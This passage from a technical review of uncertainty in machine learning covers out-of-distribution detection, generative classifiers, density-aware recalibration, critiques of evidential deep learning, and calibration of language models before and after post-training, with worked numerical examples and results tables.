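which is 0.0125 at a width of 2 mm and 0.0014 at 18 mm. A tumour of 2 mm now has nine times the density of one of 18 mm, although nothing about the patients has changed.

If we replace each value of a single continuous measurement with the share of patients below it, the density on the new scale is constant, so a perfect model gives every patient the same density. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detecting anomalies by density relies on strong assumptions that people rarely state. A hospital that applies a density threshold to pixel values, for example, assumes that pixel brightness is the right scale for deciding what is unusual.

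### Attempts to repair the test

If familiar inputs lie in a thin shell, a program can check whether an input's density is typical instead of whether it is high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this idea to groups of M inputs. A group passes if

| average of −log p(x) over the group − H | ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) for the model's own samples, and ε is a tolerance set from familiar data. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the log density of single samples has a standard deviation of about 22. The centre is 500 away from the average, so the test easily rejects it.

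Larger groups make the test more sensitive. If the log densities of some unfamiliar inputs are 10 too high on average, that shift is less than half a standard deviation for a single input but more than two standard deviations for the average of 25. Testing groups could help a hospital notice that a scanner has drifted over a week, but a doctor needs to know whether a single patient's scan is unfamiliar.

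The test also misses any unfamiliar input whose density is typical. In the example, an input whose 1,000 values are all 1 has |x|² = 1,000 and passes, although no real sample would look like that. Similarly, with a Glow model of celebrity faces, CIFAR images deviated less from the expected density than held-out faces did, even in groups of 200, so no tolerance could have rejected the CIFAR images and accepted the faces. Two other kinds of model had less overlap between the datasets, so the test's success depends on the model as well as the data.

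*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) instead compares two models. One learns the original data, and the other learns randomly altered copies, which keep the general background statistics but lose much of the meaningful content. The score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the logic by splitting each log density into a background part and a foreground part. If the two models agree about the background, it cancels.

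Suppose the background of a familiar image has a log density of −300 under both models. Its foreground has −50 under the main model and −80 under the background model, so its log-ratio score is 30. An unfamiliar image has a plain background with −100 under both models, and a foreground with −80 under the main model and −75 under the background model, so its score is −5. The score correctly ranks the familiar image higher, whereas the main model alone ranks it lower, with a total of −350 against −180 for the unfamiliar image.

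Using the ratio also answers part of Le Lan and Dinh's objection, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But someone still has to decide what counts as background, and a poor choice would bring the problem back.

The method's test on bacterial DNA is closer to real use than a test on house numbers. The model learned ten classes of bacteria and had to recognise sequences from other classes as unfamiliar. Likelihood ratios ranked an unfamiliar sequence as stranger than a familiar one in about 75% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They improved on plain density partly by reducing the influence of a background property, the share of G and C letters in a sequence. Bacteria distantly related to the known classes were easier to detect than close relatives. At that level, a laboratory would still miss many new bacteria, and it would probably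 misclassify close relatives most easily.

A third option is to measure density or distance in a classifier's features instead of in pixels, as deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) does. The features reflect what is useful for classification, but they risk feature collapse. Gillis and Trappenberg rate this family of methods among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it needs only one run of the network. For practical detection, modelling a classifier's features therefore works better than training the classifier on the joint loss.

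### Generative classifiers and misleading clues

Modelling the inputs might also make the predicted labels more reliable when data change. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* with generative classifiers, using diffusion models for images and a language model for text.

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If nearly all waterbirds in the photographs are on water, a classifier can learn to identify them by the water. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most training cases, cross-entropy on those cases is almost zero, and training does little to make the network learn what the birds look like. A model of p(x|y) has to account for the whole image, including the bird.

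The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the tissue slides, the changed data come from a hospital that supplied no training slides. For the other datasets, the figure is for the group of cases where the classifier did worst. "Best alternative" is the best of three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

| Dataset | Familiar: standard | Familiar: generative | Changed: standard | Changed: best alternative | Changed: generative |
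|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy on all five datasets when the data changed, though its lead on hair colour was only half a point. The result on tissue slides is the most relevant to medicine. On comments, the classifier improved accuracy for the worst-off group but lost almost 11 points on familiar data. Li and colleagues also found that generative classifiers have no general advantage. In a simulation with normally distributed features, the generative method did better when the genuine clue was precise but consistently worse when they made that clue noisier.

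In one experiment, they trained the same language model on the comments in three ways. When the model learned only p(y|x), accuracy on the worst-off group was 35.7%. Adding a term for p(x), by having the model predict the words first and the label last, gave 35.4%. Putting the label first, so that the model learned p(x|y), gave 61.4%. The last two versions both describe the joint distribution p(x, y), but only the label-first version improved accuracy, so a loss that adds −log p(x) to cross-entropy may not bring the benefits of a generative classifier.

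These results measure accuracy, not calibration. A smaller fall in accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. If each classifier kept an average confidence equal to its accuracy on familiar slides, the standard one would be 17 points overconfident on the new hospital's slides and the generative one 7.5. But nothing ensures that a generative classifier's confidence matches its accuracy even on familiar slides. It adds up small amounts of evidence from many parts of the input, and treating repeated evidence as independent makes the total too large. If 1,000 pixels each add 0.01 to the log odds, the total is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. If the pixels carry only a tenth as much separate evidence, the total should be 1 and the confidence 0.73, although the predicted label is the same.

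A temperature could correct such errors on familiar data, as in the diffusion classifiers of d'Hondt and colleagues, but the same temperature might not suit data from a new hospital. Diffusion classifiers are also slow because they have to run their network many times for each possible label. Li and colleagues say they currently require too much computation to be practical.

### A warning is not a probability

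Even an excellent detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't give the probability of a diagnosis. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar scans and 5% of familiar ones. At a hospital where one scan in a thousand is unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of the flagged scans are unfamiliar. At a hospital where one scan in ten is unfamiliar, 67% of them are. A calibrated probability that a scan is unfamiliar therefore requires knowing how often unfamiliar scans arrive, which can't be learned from a model of the training data.

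Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object to the usual rule of rejecting an input if it looks too unusual and otherwise trusting the softmax. The rule turns a gradual measure of how unusual an input is into complete certainty that it is either familiar or unfamiliar. It may also reject unusual inputs that are easy to classify. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz propose adding "unfamiliar" as an extra label, with a fitted function that computes its logit from a measure of how unusual the input is.

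If the logits for healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis are 2, 1 and 0, and the extra logit is 0, the four probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If a stranger scan raises the extra logit to 3, they become 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.64. To fit the function without any unfamiliar examples, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz relabel the strangest 5% of their held-out inputs as unfamiliar. They report better results than the usual rule on several ImageNet tests. But the extra probability measures how likely an input is to be among the strangest 5% of familiar inputs, so it would match the share of unfamiliar inputs in a hospital only by luck.

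Some unfamiliar scans do have a right answer among the known labels, such as a scan of ordinary pneumonia from a new machine. The doctor then needs to know how often the network is right on such scans. Detavernier and De Bock (2026) point out in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* that this can't be determined without labelled data from the new setting, even for a classifier that has learned the training distribution perfectly. The doctor can infer from a scan's unfamiliarity that the network's past accuracy may not apply, but not whether accuracy has fallen to 85% or to 55%.

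They suggest asking a different question, namely how far the distribution could change before the predicted label changed. For a generative classifier, let Δ be the joint probability of the input with its predicted label, minus the joint probability of the input with the runner-up. The prediction survives if someone replaces any share of the distribution below

Δ / (1 + Δ)

with something else. Suppose two patients both have label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but the first patient's combination of features occurs in 1% of records and the second's in 0.01%. For the first, Δ is 0.008, and the prediction survives changes of up to about 0.8%. For the second, the limit is about 0.008%. The label probabilities are identical, and only the joint distribution reveals the difference.

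Detavernier and De Bock found that such measures could rank predictions by reliability better than standard measures of uncertainty, and that combining the two could do better still. They used simple classifiers on 14 tables of at most 3,000 records. A ranking helps a hospital choose which cases to pass to a doctor first, but it doesn't give a probability that can be compared with a treatment threshold of 10%.

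### Recalibration that takes familiarity into account

Density can also adjust a network's confidence directly. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, let the temperature depend on how far an input is from the training data. At several layers of a trained network, they measure the distance s from the input's features to those of a nearby training example, such as the 50th nearest. The network's logits are then divided by

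S = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_Ls_L

The weights on the distances can't be negative, so an input's unfamiliarity never raises the confidence of a prediction. The program fits the weights on ordinary held-out data with a squared-error loss like the Brier score, and a standard correction can be applied afterwards.

With one layer, suppose w₀ is 0.82 and w₁ is 2. A familiar scan with a distance of 0.5 gets a temperature of 1.82, which turns a logit of 4 into a confidence of 0.90. A less familiar scan with the same logit and a distance of 1.2 gets a temperature of 3.22 and a confidence of 0.78. The weights were fitted only to familiar scans, so the 0.78 is an extrapolation.

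The next table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over clean images and 18 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The figures also update the results of Ovadia and colleagues with newer networks, such as the Vision Transformer.

| Data and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
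| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error in several networks, and adding distances then removed up to 44% of the remainder. Distances made no difference on Xception, and on the Vision Transformer they only undid the harm that temperature scaling had caused. For one CIFAR-100 network, adding distances to a different correction raised ECE from 11.0% to 15.0%, although Tomani and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The Brier score also improved, though usually only slightly. For VGG-16, it fell from 0.678 to 0.655.

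Their experiment also shows that a method can noticeably improve calibration under shift while hardly improving the recognition of unfamiliar objects. With DenseNet-169, using distances lowered ECE on the corrupted images by 27%. But when they used the network's confidence to tell ImageNet photographs from objects outside its categories, it ranked a random pair correctly 85.5% of the time with distances and 84.9% without. Their method also doesn't give the guarantee that Hein and colleagues wanted for inputs extremely far from the data, because Tomani and colleagues scale all features to the same length, which limits how large the distances, and therefore the temperature, can get.

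Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, brought the idea to driving, where a network has to find cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions. They tested one detector that uses cameras and one that uses a laser scanner. For each object, the detector computes 256 features. The researchers fitted a density to the features of correctly detected training objects, and let it adjust several standard corrections. For temperature scaling, the adjusted temperature is

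T × (1 + γ tanh(s × d))

where d measures how far the object's log density is from the average on the calibration data, s is a fitted sensitivity and γ limits the adjustment. The limit prevents one very strange object from receiving an extreme temperature.

Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each type of object, was one of the strongest corrections. The table shows its results with and without density. Calibration error here is the gap, in per cent, between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are real objects, averaged over object types and confidence cutoffs. The corrupted data cover ten kinds of corruption at three strengths. For the last row, the researchers trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

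| Detector and test data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, familiar | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Laser, familiar | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Laser, corrupted | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Using density cut the error in Singapore by 29%, but by only about 3% on corrupted data. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary corrections perform about the same as no correction under corruption. For the camera detector, this is true of corrections shared by all object types, which left an error of about 12%, but fitting a separate correction for each type removed over 40% of the error without using density.

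The small gain also depends on the density model. When the researchers replaced their neural density model with a simpler mixture of normal distributions, the camera detector's error on corrupted data was 7.43%, almost the same as the 7.45% without density. But the simpler model was faster, which matters in a moving car. It processed a batch of objects in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 9 milliseconds for the neural model.

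On familiar driving data, other approaches did worse than recalibration. Two training methods meant to improve calibration left the camera detector with errors of 9.3% and 9.6%, slightly above the unmodified detector's 8.6%. Both were designed for two-dimensional images. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 9.1%, and its average precision in finding objects fell from 38% to 33%. The program had to match boxes from different networks before averaging them, and it often merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. An ensemble that labels photographs well therefore may not work in a car.

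## Whether a loss can teach a network how little evidence it has

A hospital might give a patient a 70% chance of being healthy because 7,000 of 10,000 similar patients were healthy, or because seven of ten were. In the first case the true probability is almost certainly between 69% and 71%, while in the second it could plausibly be 40% or 90%. This difference doesn't matter if a doctor has to decide at once, because the expected harm of each option depends only on the average probability, but it does matter if the hospital can order another test or collect more data, since new information could change the second estimate a lot.

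A softmax output is the same in both cases. Evidential deep learning is meant to distinguish the two with a single network, by changing the network's output and its loss.

### Evidence as an output

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs a number e_k for each label. This number can't be negative, and it stands for the evidence for that label. For K labels,

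α_k = e_k + 1, S = α_1 + … + α_K, p_k = α_k / S, u = K / S

where p_k is the probability of label k and u is a measure of ignorance. The α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible list of label probabilities is. Its average is (p_1, …, p_K), and the larger S is, the more tightly it clusters around that average.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) considers a case with three possible labels and distinguishes four situations, depending on whether one label dominates and whether there is plenty of evidence. The table gives an example of each, using the labels healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis.

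| Situation | α | Probabilities | Standard deviation for "healthy" | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label dominates, much evidence | 700, 200, 100 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| One label dominates, little evidence | 7, 2, 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| Balanced, much evidence | 100, 100, 100 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| Balanced, no evidence | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | 1 |

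The loss for one training case is

Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) + λ × penalty

where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The first sum is the Brier score, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the no-evidence state, calculated after removing the evidence for the correct label, so it applies only to evidence for wrong labels. Its weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data.

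Suppose the network outputs α = (7, 2, 1) and the patient is healthy. The three terms are 0.14, 0.04 and 0.27, for a total of 0.45. Removing the evidence for pneumonia gives (7, 1, 1) and lowers the loss to 0.11. Raising the evidence for healthy, for example to (98, 1, 1), lowers it to 0.001. The loss keeps falling as this evidence grows, even though the training data contain only one label for this patient.

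The first experiments still looked good. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1, a standard network confidently classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, while the evidential network became much less certain after about 50 degrees. The evidential network also gave more even probabilities than ensembles, dropout and several Bayesian networks when trained on digits and tested on letters. Its accuracy on digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for the standard network.

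### Why one label per case isn't enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that such results can't come from the loss rewarding a network for accurately reporting how little evidence it has. Ordinary training can learn p(y|x) because the labels are drawn from it. To learn a distribution over probabilities in the same way, a network would need a sample of different probabilities for the same input, drawn from that distribution. No such sample exists, because each input has only one true probability.

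Their first result concerns losses without a penalty. If the network's distribution for "healthy" has mean m and variance v, its expected squared error is

(m − y)² + v

whatever the label y turns out to be. Any spread therefore adds to the loss, and the best output is a single point with no spread at all. After ten coin tosses with seven heads, the network does best by claiming to know that the probability is exactly 0.7. The same happens with log loss.

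A penalty for straying from the no-evidence state prevents this, but it doesn't tie the spread to the amount of data. Take ten patients with identical X-rays, seven of them healthy. For any output Q, the average loss is

0.7 × L(Q, healthy) + 0.3 × L(Q, ill)

For 10,000 patients, 7,000 of them healthy, the average loss is the same because the loss adds a penalty for every case, so the best output is also the same. Engineers could make λ smaller as the dataset grows, but then they would be setting the uncertainty themselves.

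One of the paper's simulations seems to show the opposite. With λ = 1, uncertainty about a fair coin fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000 (10.0 bits would be complete ignorance). It probably fell because the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole dataset. Multiplying both λ and the number of tosses by ten left the results almost unchanged, which supports this explanation. A penalty counted once works like the prior in ordinary Bayesian inference, so its influence fades as data accumulate.

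The 2022 paper covered only the losses proposed by then. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any loss could work as a proper scoring rule does for ordinary probabilities. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a patient's chance of being healthy is 0.7, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Both expect the label "healthy" 70% of the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can therefore make reporting their own belief strictly best for both forecasters.

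In their main theorem, Bengs and colleagues go further and claim that no loss of two broad types is even proper. A loss is proper if, whatever the true belief, no other report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. The theorem as stated in the January 2023 version is too strong. With two labels, the squared error of the average reported probability is a loss of the first type, and it is proper. But it gives both forecasters' reports the same score, so it doesn't reward either of them for reporting how much they know. Bengs and colleagues also acknowledge that their two types don't cover every possible loss.

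The theory shows that no loss calculated from a single label per case can make a network's true degree of ignorance its uniquely best output. Cross-entropy still has the true p(y|x) as its target, so the narrow reading of "represent the data distribution" is unaffected. The theory also leaves open the possibility of learning about ignorance from other information. If each scan came with two independent labels, the first forecaster would expect both to be "healthy" 49% of the time and the second 53%, so a loss on pairs of labels could distinguish the two forecasters.

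### What the learned evidence measures

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what these losses do teach. They consider the 2022 proofs erroneous, because those proofs give a single point an entropy of zero when it should be minus infinity. (The argument without a penalty doesn't use this entropy.) But their own analysis leads to a similar conclusion. For several popular losses based on log loss, the best output for an input x is

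α_k = 1 + p(k|x) / λ

With true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the target is (71, 21, 11), whether the network has trained on fifty similar patients or five million. With λ = 0.1, the target is (8, 3, 2), so u rises from 0.03 to 0.23 only because λ changed. The larger λ also worsens calibration by lowering the predicted probability of "healthy" from 0.69 to 0.62, when the true probability is 0.70.

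The squared-error loss also has a fixed target, but the target's formula is not as simple. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this loss in which the penalty applies to all the evidence, including evidence for the correct label.

Experiments on real images agreed with the theory. As Shen and colleagues increased the training data, accuracy rose but the networks' estimates of epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. A hospital that trained such a network on ten times as many scans would see hardly any change in those estimates.

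Shen and colleagues conclude that the total S works as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Training pushes S towards a large value on familiar images, and some methods also push it down on a chosen set of unfamiliar ones. This closely resembles training a classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated logits, which joint energy-based models use for density, is high on familiar inputs and low on others. On CIFAR-10, detection kept improving as λ was reduced to 0.0001, which sets a target of about 10,000 units of evidence per image. No image had close to 10,000 near-copies in the training data, so the number can't be a count of relevant cases.

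These networks are also not reliably good detectors. In the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, evidential deep learning and a related method, Posterior Network, did worse than a single ordinary network at choosing which predictions to withhold. They were also among the worst at recognising unrelated photographs, where deep ensembles did well. The early successes on digits and small photographs are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods work on larger tasks.

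### Setting the evidence from a model of the inputs

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) accept most of this criticism in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They show that evidential training is equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a model where each patient has a list of label probabilities unrelated to any other patient's. Each list then has only one label to support it, and λ sets how much that label counts.

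Their remedy is to stop learning the amount of evidence from the labels. In a small region around x, the expected number of training cases is roughly proportional to n × p(x), where n is the size of the dataset. They therefore set

α_k = 1 + n × p(x) × p(k|x)

An ordinary classifier estimates p(k|x), and a separate density model estimates p(x). The classifier can be of any kind, including a random forest, and each model runs only once per new case.

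Suppose n is 10,000 and a scan has a density of 0.01, with label probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The evidence totals 100 and α is (71, 21, 11). With ten times as much data, the evidence would total 1,000. If another scan has the same label probabilities but a density of 0.000001, its evidence totals 0.01 and the three final probabilities are all close to one third. A hospital would want a network to give similarly even probabilities for an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a cat. Carlotti and colleagues prove that if the estimates of the density and the label probabilities both approach the true values as data accumulate, the Dirichlet distribution converges to the true p(y|x). They also report better robustness and calibration under distribution shift.

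In this method, p(x) determines how far to trust p(y|x), which gives the wide reading of "represent the data distribution" a clear purpose. The two models train separately, so the method doesn't require a joint loss.

The formula also has the weaknesses of density. In the earlier example of tumours between 0 and 20 mm wide, the density is 0.05 per millimetre or 0.5 per centimetre. With 1,000 patients, the formula therefore gives 50 units of evidence if width is measured in millimetres and 500 if it is measured in centimetres. To get an actual count, someone has to decide how large a region around x contains "similar" patients. The proof still holds because a constant factor stops mattering with unlimited data, but a hospital has limited data. And if a density model assigns higher density to house numbers than to the animals it trained on, as Glow did, the formula assigns more evidence to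 the house numbers.

Posterior Network, from 2020, used density in a similar way. It multiplies how common each label is by the density of the input's features within that label. With perfect estimates, its formula would agree with Carlotti and colleagues' on the same inputs, by Bayes' rule. Its poor results in the ImageNet benchmark are therefore a reason for caution about their method too. Shen and colleagues also found that density models can fail when used this way, even with a moderate number of dimensions. Carlotti and colleagues' separate estimates may work better, but their theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular dataset.

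### Disagreement among networks

A Bayesian neural network represents ignorance as a probability distribution over its weights. Engineers choose a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each setting of the weights before training, and Bayes' rule updates it with the data. Predictions average over the resulting distribution. One prior covers the whole dataset, rather than each case having its own, so its influence shrinks as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues think learning about ignorance has to be Bayesian in this sense, and that the stated uncertainty will always depend partly on the prior.

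Deep ensembles get a similar effect by training several networks from different random starts. A common measure of their disagreement is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

In the earlier example, five networks averaged about 0.60 for pneumonia, with three at 0.99 and two at 0.01. The entropy of the average is 0.67 and the average entropy is 0.06, so disagreement is 0.62. If all five networks predict 0.60, the average is almost the same but disagreement is zero. More data could settle the question in the first case, while in the second the networks model the outcome as random.

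This takes far more computation than running one network once. Ten networks take ten times as much computation to train and use. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, variational inference, which approximates the distribution over weights with a simpler one, doubles the number of parameters and still requires averaging many sampled predictions. Methods that sample the weights more accurately need more computation, and approximations that need little computation often differ substantially from the distribution they approximate.

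Disagreement between networks is also a good measure of ignorance only if, as data accumulate, the networks come to agree on familiar inputs but keep disagreeing on unfamiliar ones, an assumption Shen and colleagues state explicitly. Ensembles did well on altered photographs, but nothing guarantees that networks with the same design and data will disagree on inputs they all get wrong.

To fix the evidential network, Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution that fits all their predictions. This avoids Bengs and colleagues' objection, because each input now comes with a sample of probabilities instead of one label. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method was among the best at both detecting unfamiliar images and identifying likely mistakes, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset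 grew. The extra networks add computation during training but not for each new patient. But the single network can only be as good as the disagreement it learns from. If every network in the group recognises waterbirds by the water, they will all label a landbird photographed over a lake as a waterbird, and the single network will output high evidence for that wrong label.

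## What language models show about fitting the data distribution

Language models are the largest test so far of training a network to fit its data distribution. In pre-training, engineers train a network to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text from the tokens before it. For a text with tokens y_1, …, y_N, the loss is

−log p(y_1) − log p(y_2 | y_1) − … − log p(y_N | y_1, …, y_(N−1))

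Each term is ordinary cross-entropy, with the next token as the label and the preceding text as the input. The terms sum to −log p(y_1, …, y_N), so the same loss also fits the probability of the whole text. Minimizing it therefore trains the model to "represent the data distribution" in both senses. A model trained on questions followed by answers learns both how likely the question is and how likely an answer is, given the question. Training avoids the slow sampling that joint energy-based models need, because a softmax over the possible next tokens makes their probabilities sum to one at every step.

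Since log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and most of the text appears only once in training, we should expect a pre-trained model to be calibrated when it predicts the next token. Whether this calibration gives useful confidence in an answer depends on what we mean by confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The token probability is the probability of a single next token, such as 0.5 for "Paris" as the first word. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it. If the three wordings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.9.

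Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "95%". These digits are tokens too, so pre-training fits them to how people write about their confidence. Log loss doesn't require them to match the total probability the model assigns to answers with the same meaning.

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the probability of that token is practically the same as the probability of the answer's meaning. This is why most of the early evidence comes from such questions.

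### Multiple-choice questions before and after post-training

Companies turn a pre-trained base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher rewards for its answers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used multiple-choice questions to compare the model before and after post-training. Its charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the pre-trained model was well calibrated and that calibration was much worse after reinforcement learning.

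Newer models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models whose developers had released both versions. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The assistants answered in their usual chat format.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Base: accuracy (%) | Base: ECE | Assistant: accuracy (%) | Assistant: ECE |
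|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 62.8 | 0.07 | 69.1 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 74.0 | 0.06 | 79.3 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 67.7 | 0.04 | 73.0 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 81.4 | 0.04 | 83.2 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 49.5 | 0.06 | 58.1 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 73.0 | 0.10 | 74.5 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised both accuracy and calibration error in every model. The small Gemma assistant was right 58% of the time with an ECE of 0.42, so its confidence must have been close to 100% on nearly every question. The Brier score also got worse for all six, from an average of 0.15 to 0.23, so the better accuracy didn't make up for the worse probabilities. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that these figures cover all four options. The small Gemma assistant's Brier score of 0.42 is too high for an average over four options at that accuracy, so they probably cover only the chosen answer.)

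The researchers also ran the assistants without the chat format. Post-training alone accounted for 0.13 of the 0.16 average rise in ECE, and the chat format added the rest.

Later training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened.

### Calibration over meanings

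Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the question to open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used a program, often another language model, to group those with the same meaning. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer counts as Paris with 70% confidence.

Pre-training doesn't score meanings, so this kind of calibration is surprising. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it using a result from Błasiok and colleagues: a model is calibrated exactly when adjusting its outputs can't lower its expected loss. A model that is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70% could lower its loss by making every wording of its top answer a little less likely. But a language model produces one token at a time, so it would have to start this adjustment at the first token.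 It can do this only if it can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

They prove the link between calibration and adjustments for any way of grouping answers. They assume, plausibly but without proof, that pre-training finds all the easy adjustments.

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first, because the final answer then depends on reasoning they haven't written yet. It doesn't predict calibration for models trained with a loss other than cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on trivia, difficult factual questions and two sets of maths problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

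Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on maths. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reached the same number, the confidence would be 60%, but the most common number was almost always right.

The post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example answers with cross-entropy did little harm to calibration, but direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answer people prefer in each pair, made it much worse.

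An example shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Now suppose the model is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Giving A 70% of the time yields an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while always giving A yields 0.70. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model's probability of giving A towards 1, even though A has only a 70% chance of being right.

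### Stated confidence in current models

Many companies don't give users access to token probabilities, and sampling 50 answers is expensive, so people often have to rely on the confidence a model states. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, maths, the exact wording of books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. For each question, the model gave an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer was right.

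Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also includes refinement error, so a model can do worse than the random guesser and still be perfectly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model can't score above 0.25, however, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show severe miscalibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

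Newer models still differ widely in calibration. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% on almost every answer and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

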